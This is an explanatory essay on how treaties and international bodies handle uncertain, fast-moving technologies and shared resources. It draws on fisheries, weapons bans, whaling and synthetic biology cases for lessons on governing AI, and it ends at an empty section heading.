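# How international bodies foresee, monitor and review fast-changing technologies and shared resources, and what this teaches for AI

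## Why international rules fall behind what they govern

International regimes are the treaties, bodies, rules and routines by which states govern one issue, such as the ozone layer, Atlantic tuna or the radio frequencies that satellites use. Most regimes centre on a treaty, and the states bound by it are called its parties. A treaty takes years to write and often years more to change, because each party has to consent. What it governs can change in the meantime, as firms release new products, fish stocks crash or chemists find that a compound everyone thought safe is harmful. Over the past half-century or so, international bodies have tried many ways to keep up with such changes, including expert panels, inspections, scheduled reviews and faster procedures for changing rules.

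Diplomats at the United Nations are in their fourteenth year of talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a human decision. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists say that drones able to strike targets on their own are already in use in a few conflict zones.

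Slowness is only part of the problem with rules on killer robots. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Better procedure will not produce a rule that the main arms makers do not want. But many regimes have fallen behind even where the parties broadly shared an aim, and in those cases design matters a good deal. The designer has to decide what the rule should be now, with limited knowledge, and how it can change as knowledge improves without every government having to renegotiate it from the start.

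### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire cannot tell which will burn, but its records show roughly how many will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like this, where somebody can put a number on the chances. Ordinary statistics are adequate for handling risk.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American research organisation that helped develop the field, gives much the same definition, and adds that the people who disagree may be those with a stake in the decision. Any one of these disagreements is enough to make uncertainty deep. Climate policy has had all three at some point. Researchers differ over how particular regions will respond to warming,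 whether anyone can honestly assign probabilities to future emissions, and how much weight to give people not yet born.

More research can sometimes resolve deep uncertainty by supplying missing data, but not always. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the science of biodiversity, defines uncertainty to include disagreement about what is "known or even knowable", and measurement cannot settle disagreements about values. A regime that waits for experts to agree before it makes rules may therefore never make them.

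### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years people can still steer it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma".

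Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 the design or use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is hard, partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses a political reason as well. As a technology spreads, firms and other groups form around it and gain an interest in its survival.

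Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little cost. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options alive, build systems that keep working when someone makes a mistake, and make experts less dogmatic. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly but discuss these remedies much less, or reduce them to a continual search for errors.

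Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much to spend. In 1908 no one could have priced a programme for monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one knew that exhaust fumes needed monitoring. To decide how much flexibility is worth paying for, a planner needs at least a rough forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge said nobody could have such a forecast. Croy draws the more modest conclusion that prediction is a matter of degree and that some of the paths under development should be easy to reverse.

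The objection seems right, but it probably applies less to treaties than to machines, since adding a review clause is much easier than rebuilding a car industry. It still applies to some extent, because companies and governments rely on rules when they invest, and a rule that may change in three years is worth less to them.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, mainly in the United States and other industrial democracies, and finds that control often caught up with technology despite the dilemma. It did so most reliably where the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known pollutants, which regulators know how to handle. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and later cleaned them up. Nuclear power and civil aviation were controlled well for a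 different reason. Their accidents are rare, complicated and hard to predict, but their operators are competent and either few in number or using highly standardised equipment, and nearly everyone accepts several layers of precaution.

Regulators struggled when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already on sale. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland linked to ozone loss in the 1970s. Regulators also struggled when the harm depended mostly on how people chose to use a technology, and when a technology was so loosely defined that a rule about it would probably not cover what it was meant to. The article puts artificial intelligence among these loosely defined technologies.

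This evidence is encouraging but limited in two ways. The article concedes that catching up late counts as success only if nature can withstand the delay without a sudden collapse. The record also comes mostly from national regulators, who can tighten a rule without getting many other governments to agree.

Uncertainty also tends to push decisions towards overuse. The same article describes an argument by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters about fisheries and similar resources. When nobody is sure how many fish can safely be caught, they argue, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and the fleet catches too many. On this view, overfishing can happen even when a fisheries body has honest scientists and sensible laws.

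### Where a treaty's years go

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, shows the stages of making a treaty. States first negotiate and adopt a text. They then sign it, which signals an intention to join but does not yet bind them to its terms. Each state binds itself later by ratifying, usually after its parliament has approved the treaty and its officials have worked out which domestic laws must change. Once a set number of states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and becomes law for them.

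Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty on 19 June 2023 after nearly two decades of talks, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026). Formal negotiations took up only the last part of that time, a little over five years according to Ackerson's *Governing the Unowned Ocean*. The treaty needed sixty ratifications and reached that number 27 months after adoption. It took effect on 17 January 2026, after a fixed delay of 120 days.

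Even when the treaty became law, many of the arrangements for running it were not in place. A preparatory commission was still drafting the rules of procedure and the financial rules for the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of all the states a treaty binds. AIDA's *Historic High Seas Treaty enters into force* (2026) describes the conference as the treaty's decision-making body and says its first meeting was expected within a year. Ratification and the waiting period together took about an eighth of the whole time, and most of the years were spent agreeing on a text.

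With other treaties, the delay comes later, between signature and entry into force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. By the end of June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Even after the fifth ratification, the convention cannot enter into force for at least three months.

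Amending a treaty means repeating much of the process of making it. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A government that prefers the old rule can decline to ratify the new one, and the parties may then be bound by different versions of the same treaty for years. Quicker procedures exist, but drafters have to write them into the original treaty, and few governments are keen at that stage to give up a veto over rules they have not seen.

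### Treaties built in stages

States can reach a first agreement sooner if they leave the hard parts for later. They can first adopt a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and institutions, and later add specific duties through further treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this two-step process may be the most workable form for a treaty on AI. They also warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and propose that an AI convention include firm obligations from the start on matters where states already converge. Their caution is justified because each protocol must be ratified separately, so states may adopt a convention sooner but never add the specific duties.

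Treaty drafters often move technical detail into an annex, which is a list or schedule attached to the main text. An annex may name the banned chemicals or the protected species. Many treaties let the conference of the parties change an annex more easily than the main articles, so the choice of what to put there affects how easily the rules can be updated.

Consensus rules also slow agreement, because a decision passes only if no party objects. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement. ABC News pointed out that a deal under such a rule was likely to be limited to weak terms that every country could accept. Voting gets a text adopted sooner but may leave out the states whose conduct matters most. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons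 that passed over the objections of the United States and Russia would bind neither of them.

### Two ways to plan

A treaty with fixed limits and no provision for revising them relies on a forecast being right. The RAND page calls this way of thinking "predict-then-act", in which planners forecast the future, choose the best policy for it, then check how much that choice depends on the forecast. The planners of the Channel Tunnel worked this way. Most of their studies left out competition from cheap airlines and the ferry operators' price cuts, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted.

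The alternative is to act provisionally, watch what happens and revise. Lempert (2025) argues for this kind of planning in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, and an earlier presentation by Lempert shows how it reverses the usual order of analysis. Analysts start with a proposed strategy, test it against many different futures to find the ones in which it fails, and then repair it. Some methods also specify in advance which measurements will trigger which response.

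Diplomats have a particular reason to like this order, because governments that disagree about the future can still agree on a policy without first settling the science, provided the policy works tolerably well under each side's forecast.

Provisional action has drawbacks, which its advocates at RAND discuss less than its benefits. Someone has to pay for the monitoring. When the probabilities are well known and there are few options, a simple forecast is enough and costs less. A promise to revisit a question can also be a polite way of dropping it. The Geneva agreement of November 2026 is such a promise, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

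### A cycle of six tasks

What separates a working provisional rule from a dropped question is mostly whether anyone has the job of coming back to it. For an international regime that job has six parts:

1. Restrain or permit: governments decide whether an activity may go ahead while the evidence is still thin.
2. Look ahead: somebody searches for early signs of developments that may matter later, which is known as horizon scanning.
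3. Assess: a standing group of experts, an assessment panel, reports to governments on the state of knowledge.
4. Measure: inspectors, instruments or the parties' own reports show what states and companies are actually doing.
5. Review: the parties meet on a schedule to examine how the treaty is working (a review conference) or how far they have come towards its goals (a stocktake).
6. Change the rule, after which the work begins again.

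In practice the tasks overlap, and a good assessment may mean revisiting the first decision. OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies that stand the test* has a comparable list for AI policy: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. These are components more than steps, and they don't include scheduled review. That seems a real omission, because a regime with excellent scientists and careful inspectors will still fail if no meeting has the duty to act on their findings.

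Most of the experience with these tasks comes from eight regimes.

| Issue | Main treaty or body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention (1985) and its Montreal Protocol (1987) | Parties phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |
| Climate | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) and Paris Agreement (2015) | States set their own targets and check collective progress every five years |
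| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans the weapons, without an inspectorate |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans the weapons, with a standing organisation that inspects |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Bars most parties from acquiring the weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material |
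| Fisheries | Regional fisheries management organisations | Member governments set catch limits for shared stocks |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Member governments set safety and pollution rules for ships |
| Satellites | International Telecommunication Union | Member governments share out radio frequencies and orbital positions |

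## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is in

The cycle begins with deciding whether to restrain a new activity before anyone has shown harm. An early ban may give up real benefits to prevent a danger that never existed, while waiting leads to Collingridge's dilemma. Lawyers call early restraint the precautionary approach, and the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 requires states to apply it in fisheries. States must be more cautious when information is poor, and may not use a lack of scientific evidence as a reason to do nothing (Vylegzhanin, Young and Berkman 2020, *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement*).

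Governments endorse this principle more often than they make sacrifices to follow it. The clearest case of governments acting on it is a fisheries treaty for the waters around the North Pole.

### An ocean closed before anyone fished it

The central Arctic Ocean contains about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas. Ice used to cover all of it year-round. By the time governments negotiated the treaty, summer melting left open water in up to 40% of the area, according to IISD. Nobody had ever fished there commercially, and scientists did not know whether it held anything worth catching. Without a treaty, any country's ships could have fished there without limit.

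Ten parties signed the agreement in October 2018. Canada, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Norway, Russia and the United States have Arctic coasts. The others, China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, are interested in Arctic waters and have fleets that can reach them. The agreement took effect on 25 June 2021, after all ten had ratified it.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* sets a condition on commercial fishing, though people usually call it a ban. A party may let its ships fish commercially only under rules from a regional fisheries body or interim rules that the parties adopt. One existing body covers part of the area, and no such rules exist for the rest, so in practice the condition keeps commercial fleets out.

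The treaty also gave the parties two years to set up a joint programme to research and monitor what lives there, with an agreed system for sharing data. Their scientists must meet at least every two years, and at least two months before the governments do, so that the governments have the findings before they decide. The governments then consider whether the fish could support a sustainable fishery and, if so, whether to start negotiations to create a body to manage it.

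The agreement runs for 16 years, until 2037. Substantive decisions need consensus, so during that time any one party can block rules that would open the fishery. After that, the agreement renews for five years at a time, but any one party can end it by objecting to a renewal. A party can also leave on six months' notice.

The parties have missed two deadlines to adopt rules for exploratory fishing, meaning small catches taken to learn whether a fishery could last. The first was June 2024, which the parties extended by a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules*. They were still working on the rules in June 2026, according to *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (Balton, 2026). The delay has done little harm, because no party may authorise exploratory fishing until the rules exist. WWF, the conservation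 group, preferred a delay to weak rules.

Slow research is a more serious problem. Four years after the treaty took effect, its scientific group was still writing standard methods for collecting data. According to the CAOFA Conference of the Parties' *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), the group's chair told the governments that the programme depended heavily on their resources and asked for more. Without that support, the parties may reach 2037 knowing little more than they did in 2018.

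### Why ten governments could agree

Several of these governments had already watched a similar fishery collapse. In the 1980s foreign fleets found pollock in the "Donut Hole", a pocket of high seas in the Bering Sea between American and Soviet waters. Reported catches rose from 181,200 tons in 1984 to more than 1.4 million in 1989 (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023, *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*). American fisheries managers called for a moratorium in 1988. The other fishing nations were profiting and saw the request as self-serving, since neither coastal state had closed its own pollock fishery. By 1992 the catch had fallen to 10,000 tons. Six countries signed a treaty in 1994, when almost nothing was left to catch, and the stock has never recovered.

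Cod fishing in the "Loophole", a high-seas pocket between Norway and Russia, followed a similar course. The two countries tried blacklists and boycotts against the Icelandic fleet with little effect, and Iceland settled in 1999, after the catch had fallen steeply.

The United States therefore began its Arctic effort by closing its own waters north of Alaska in 2009, before any fleet worked there. After five years of talks, the coastal states agreed on a non-binding declaration in 2015. Iceland objected to five countries deciding for everyone, and the coastal states widened the talks. The Arctic Council, the region's main forum, had recognised China, Japan and South Korea only as observers, but now they gained recognition as Arctic powers. They also rejected a European proposal to put a Europe-based scientific council in charge of the research, which is why the treaty has a joint programme.

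Nobody had to give up an income for the ban on fishing in the central Arctic. Calderwood and Ulmer think restrictions are much easier to impose before a fishery exists. The Donut Hole in the Bering Sea supports their view, since the United States and Russia wanted a moratorium there too but could not get one while the fishing was good. The parties to the Arctic ban also didn't have to agree on whether fish would come. If none came, no one would lose income, and if they did, there would be time to study them.

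But a drawback of acting early is that few governments care about a fishery that does not yet exist. Russian officials showed little interest at first because they expected no commercial stock to move that far north. Getting from a 2008 resolution of the US Congress to a signed treaty took ten years and an open letter from two thousand scientists.

The Arctic case is limited evidence. Calderwood and Ulmer rely heavily on anonymous interviews with participants, and Balton chaired the negotiations. Most importantly, no one has yet had to give up anything to comply with the ban. Pollock are moving north, and in 2020 Russia was preparing to open a fishery in its own waters beyond the Bering Strait. The treaty will be hardest to keep if a valuable stock moves into the high seas.

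In the Antarctic, by contrast, fishing began before governments acted. In October 2026, governments meeting in Hobart failed for a tenth year to agree on new marine reserves there, or on revised rules for catching krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) describes growing pressure to expand the catch.

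### A weapon banned on the verge of production

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and that at least eight countries were researching lasers that would attack eyesight. There was little doubt about the likely harm. The Red Cross had identified an American soldier, blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991, as one of the first known victims. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States had sent two laser systems to the Gulf War without using them, and its military lawyers considered deliberate blinding lawful.

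Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again in 1988 without success. In September 1995 the Pentagon dropped its opposition, and the following month a conference reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted the ban as a new protocol, which took effect in July 1998. In a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the Red Cross called it the first ban on a weapon before battlefield use since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868.

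Negotiators drew the ban on blinding laser weapons narrowly, so few people outside the laboratories and firms developing them stood to lose much. According to the ICRC, the ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses. Rangefinders and targeting lasers remain legal.

The same conference also had the larger task of tightening the rules on landmines, which it did not finish, according to SIPRI. Armies all over the world owned and relied on mines. The same delegates, under the same consensus rule, were able to ban the weapon that no army had yet deployed. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because mines were also cheap and militarily useful. Governments adopted stronger mine rules in 1996, and many signed a full ban in 1997, after years of publicity about maimed civilians.

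*To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, published by Just Security, criticizes the protocol on blinding lasers for having no end date. It points out that the Red Cross based its case on blindness being incurable, which medicine may change, and that the law still permits lasers that burn people to death. The second objection is stronger, because a ban on one named technology can leave worse ones legal, whereas a cure for some blindness would hardly make it acceptable to blind soldiers on purpose.

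### Weather as a weapon

The 1977 environmental modification convention was only partly an early ban, because the United States had already used one of the techniques it was meant to control. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon and wash out supply routes, though it was never clear how much extra rain fell. Nobody had shown that a state could set off an earthquake or redirect a hurricane, but scientists could not rule out future methods of doing so.

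The United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of the Environmental Modification Convention in 1975. The treaty bars hostile manipulation of the environment that has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another party. Negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Mexico and other countries objected that this threshold implied that anything smaller was permitted.

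Neither superpower had a weapon of this kind that it valued, so both gave up very little by accepting the ban. The treaty has no expiry date and provides for review conferences, but the parties have held only two, in 1984 and 1992. The treaty may have discouraged research into such weapons, but there is no way to tell, because nobody has found a practical one. It is therefore weak evidence that early bans work.

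### The whaling ban and its missing exit

The whaling moratorium was late by comparison. Industrial fleets had already reduced blue whales and several other species to a small fraction of their former numbers. Scientists were still uncertain about the more plentiful species, such as the minke whale, and about how many animals hunters could safely take. The International Whaling Commission had adopted a method in the 1970s for setting catch limits, but it required better data than the scientists had.

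In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to complete a comprehensive assessment by 1990 and then consider other limits. The whaling countries had jobs and money at stake, and the Commission's rules let a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Japan and Peru later withdrew their objections.

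The scientists worked through the assessment stock by stock and developed a new method for setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It needs only the record of past catches, estimates of current whale numbers and the margin of error in those estimates, and it sets lower limits when the estimates are poor. They tested it by simulating a century of whaling under conditions meant to make it fail, such as biased surveys and inaccurate catch records. Similar procedures now set catch limits for some tuna stocks.

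The Commission still did not use the procedure. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest in 1993. The Commission accepted the procedure in principle the next year, but members wanted a system of inspectors and observers before any whaling resumed, and talks on that system broke down in the 2000s. Raising a catch limit above zero takes a three-quarters majority, so the moratorium stayed. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same in its own waters.

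Many whale populations have grown since, and conservationists have good reason to call the moratorium a success, but it failed as a temporary measure. By the time the scientists had an answer, many members opposed killing whales at all, however many there were. The three-quarters rule made the ban very hard to lift, whereas the Arctic treaty will be very easy to end after 2037. A government asked to accept a "temporary" ban today has good reason to look at the voting rule before the science.

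### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons also started early. Little more than a year after an advocacy group's report proposed a ban, more than eighty states met to discuss it (Crootof, 2015, *The Killer Robots Are Here*). Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered the laser protocol as the model. Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the comparison missed crucial differences.

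One difference is that states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, so nobody could say exactly what a ban would remove. Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. On a broader definition, they had existed for years. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts missiles that home in on radar, defences that shoot down incoming fire, and many self-guided munitions. A government that already owned such systems could reasonably fear losing them.

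Critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is that computers cannot reliably tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. That may change as the technology improves, so the objection supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, proposed that countries adopt national moratoria while they worked out a policy, but the campaign launched that spring sought a permanent ban.

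*Handle With Care* (2022) records that a review conference of the weapons convention failed to reach consensus on autonomous weapons. States agreed to start developing rules only in November 2026, after about 13 years of discussion, and armies kept developing the weapons during those talks. The Arctic treaty also took 13 years, from the American resolution to entry into force, but nobody built an Arctic fishing industry in that time.

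### The case for preparing and waiting

Some writers on AI conclude that early treaties are mostly a waste of effort. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. Experts often understand a danger for years while governments do nothing. A disaster then makes inaction harder to justify and weakens the states that had been blocking a deal. The chance to reach agreement is brief, and governments will waste it if they have to start from nothing. The paper therefore recommends preparing treaty drafts, technical institutes and lines of communication in advance.

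In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues more fundamentally that countries' interests in an AI treaty conflict, whereas its advocates tend to see a coordination problem that a clever enough design could solve to everyone's satisfaction. The United States wants little from other countries on AI, and both it and China would have to expose closely guarded models to inspectors. Governments will also keep changing their minds about what AI is for. A bargain struck over deepfakes or jobs may collapse when ministers start to see AI as a military asset. The EU's AI Act nearly failed for this sort of reason, when it went from a technical matter to a political one halfway through.

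Leicht's main precedent for AI agreements is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The race to build warships continued for years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht expects AI agreements to be narrow and to come out of late-night crisis meetings, and wants short, modular proposals prepared in advance.

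The response to Chernobyl fits this account well. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and other countries learned of it only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By 26 September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing assistance afterwards. The notification convention came into force a month later. Negotiators worked this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

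But both conventions deal with what happens after an accident. The rules in them had already been drafted and required little of governments, which adopted them quickly after the crisis. The safety of the reactors themselves was a more demanding subject, and governments did not adopt a treaty on it until 1994, eight years later. That treaty relies on national reports and peer review, without detailed binding standards.

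The laser protocol is a harder case for Chatham House, since no disaster, such as mass blindings, preceded it. It fits Leicht's argument better, because incentives still shifted. Sweden's idea failed twice, then passed once the Pentagon changed its position, and years of earlier proposals had given delegates something to adopt.

The Arctic case suggests that interests can line up behind an agreement either before an industry exists, when nobody has much to lose, or after it has collapsed, when little is left to protect. The Donut Hole treaty came after a collapse, too late to save the fish. The Arctic agreement came before an industry existed, but its negotiators were influenced by their memory of the Donut Hole collapse.

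Wilkinson and colleagues studied only crises, so their cases cannot show how often foresight succeeds, and they admit that crises do not reliably produce good rules. Their advice to prepare drafts for a crisis is still sound, because a draft is equally useful if a chance to adopt it comes earlier. The chance to act early has probably passed for the most advanced AI models, since the companies building them are already among the most valuable in the world, but it may remain for particular uses that nobody yet sells or deploys. Waiting is hardest to defend where the first disaster could be irreversible.

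### Questions to answer before choosing a temporary ban

1. **Could people repair the harm if it came?** If they could, at a bearable cost, allowing the activity and watching it closely may be better than a ban.
2. **Who would lose income or military strength, and is that group growing?** A group that is growing fast is a reason to hurry. Losers can sometimes be won over, as when chemical firms with substitutes to sell backed the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants that warm the climate.
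3. **Can an inspector tell what the ban covers?** If the line is vague, each government will imagine the version that hurts it most.
4. **Are all the states able to carry on the activity inside the agreement?** If one stays out, it may collect the gains that the others have given up.
5. **How will anyone learn enough to end the ban, and who will pay?** A complete ban can cut off the experience that a later decision needs. A small exception for research helps, like the one in the ocean fertilisation amendment of 2013, provided that it cannot grow into the banned activity.
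6. **What finding would justify lifting it?** Governments that would refuse whatever the finding should say so at the start and negotiate a permanent ban.
7. **What happens on the last day if the parties disagree?** The ban can lapse, continue for a fixed period or continue until a set majority lifts it, and the parties should choose before they know which of them the choice will favour.

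## Scanning for developments that are not yet on the agenda

Satellites showed the Arctic ice retreating years before any fishing fleet could arrive, so governments had time to close the central Arctic Ocean to fishing. Most new technologies start less visibly, in a laboratory paper or a patent filing. Horizon scanners look for these early signs and usually produce a short list of subjects for governments to watch.

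### How a scan works

William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, has led a yearly scan for new issues in conservation since 2009. A couple of dozen specialists ask their colleagues for ideas and each submit a few. Everyone then scores every idea, favouring those that are new, likely and important, and notes whether they had heard of it before. The organisers vary the order of the list between scorers, because people get tired towards the end. People who did not propose an idea look into its weaknesses. The group then meets to debate the remaining ideas, scores them again and publishes the top fifteen.

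The second round of scoring borrows from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts give their estimates separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds stop when the answers stop changing, even if the experts still disagree. Anonymity helps because people in an open meeting tend to follow whoever is most senior or sounds most certain.

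Scores help a government choose what to look at, but not how to respond. For that, scanners often write scenarios, which are contrasting accounts of possible futures, and ask how today's rules would cope with each. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, and King's College London did this for biological weapons. They mapped hypothetical routes from acquiring a germ to turning it into a weapon and listed what an outsider could observe along the way. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, they then compared those signs with the information that states already exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention, and found gaps.

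Some practitioners also use backcasting, which starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that would lead there. Balzer, a foresight practitioner, combines it with scenarios and stress tests over six workshops.

Someone then has to hand the results to people who can act on them. At a meeting that UNIDIR helped convene in August 2026, scientific advisers stressed that their advice has an effect only after someone translates it for diplomats. They recommended short briefs and informal conversations.

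### When an average hides a split

Most scans rank subjects by multiplying likelihood by impact and averaging across the experts. The table uses invented numbers to show one such round, in which eight experts score three possible developments from 1 to 10 for likelihood within ten years. For simplicity, they all give the same score for impact.

| Development | Likelihood, by expert | Average likelihood | Impact | Priority score |
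|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes that digest plastic waste | 7, 6, 7, 8, 7, 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| Fish feed grown in vats | 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 5, 6, 4 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| A vaccine that spreads by itself among wild animals | 1, 1, 1, 8, 1, 1, 9, 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

If the organisers send governments the top two, the vaccine is left out. But two experts rated it at 72 and 81, higher than anyone rated anything else, and no expert put its likelihood at 3, the average. Using the median would hide this split even more, since the median likelihood is 1.

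The organisers should ask the two dissenters for their reasons before the next round. They may know of an experiment that the others have missed, in which case the other scores should rise, or they may be relying on a rumour. If nobody changes their score, the organisers should tell governments that six experts think the vaccine very unlikely, two think it very likely, and all eight think it would matter a great deal. This is deep uncertainty in the sense used earlier, and a single score of 27 hides it. Knowing that they disagree only about likelihood also helps the experts look for evidence that would change one side's mind.

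### Synthetic biology in the biodiversity convention

The 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) have tried to make scanning for developments in synthetic biology a routine part of the treaty's work. Synthetic biology is a loose name for designing or redesigning genes, cells and whole organisms. It covers bacteria that clean up pollution as well as gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population, for instance to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The United States, which has much of the industry, is not a party.

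Since 2008 the Convention on Biological Diversity has had a procedure for adding "new and emerging issues" to its agenda if they meet seven criteria. Synthetic biology came up in 2010, and the parties spent years arguing over whether it met the criteria. In 2018 they agreed that they needed regular horizon scanning, and in December 2022 they set it up, but only for one intersessional period, the gap of about two years between conferences. *Biodiversity meeting agrees on limited action on technology and synthetic biology* (Lim, 2022) points out that nothing guaranteed the process would continue, although it was supposed to be regular.

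The CBD Secretariat's *Synthetic biology* (2024) describes a process of gathering information, compiling and organising it, and then having a group of experts from several disciplines assess it. The subjects raised included self-spreading vaccines for wildlife and the use of artificial intelligence to design organisms.

The parties did not build on this work when they met in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. Some of them made concerted efforts to "de-establish" the process, according to *COP16* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2024). The final decision did not explicitly continue it, though some assessment went on at a reduced scale. The parties created a new expert group to identify the benefits of synthetic biology as well as its possible harms. They also ordered a plan to help countries build skills and obtain the technology (CBD Secretariat, *Synthetic biology*, 2026).

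The new group met in Montreal in May 2026, more than eighteen months after the Cali decision. According to the CBD's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), it had to consider benefits and harms in relation to the convention's three objectives and to the Kunming-Montreal framework, the set of global nature targets that governments adopted in 2022. An early draft of the next decision listed five areas for further work:

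- uses in conservation
- artificial cells, synthetic genomes and artificial biochemical pathways
- artificial intelligence and computational biology
- cleaning up pollution and reducing waste
- engineering communities of microbes

IIFB (2026), the forum that represents indigenous peoples at the convention, proposed adding a sixth: the social, economic and cultural effects on indigenous peoples and local communities.

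Governments discussed the draft in Nairobi in July and August, first in the CBD's scientific advisory body. They described the group's work on impacts as "preliminary" and its examples as "illustrative and not a result of an assessment". The draft that the advisory body sent to the next conference had many square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. Brackets enclosed a paragraph on the importance of anticipatory approaches and another passage recognising the need for regular horizon scanning. Delegates also could not agree whether to "remind" or "urge" parties to take precautions.

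The conference met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and adopted nearly fifty decisions. By then, the parties had completed one round of scanning in the eight years since they agreed that regular scanning was needed. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology among the subjects on which governments negotiated decisions, but it does not give the terms or show whether regular scanning has resumed.

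### Scanning outside a negotiation

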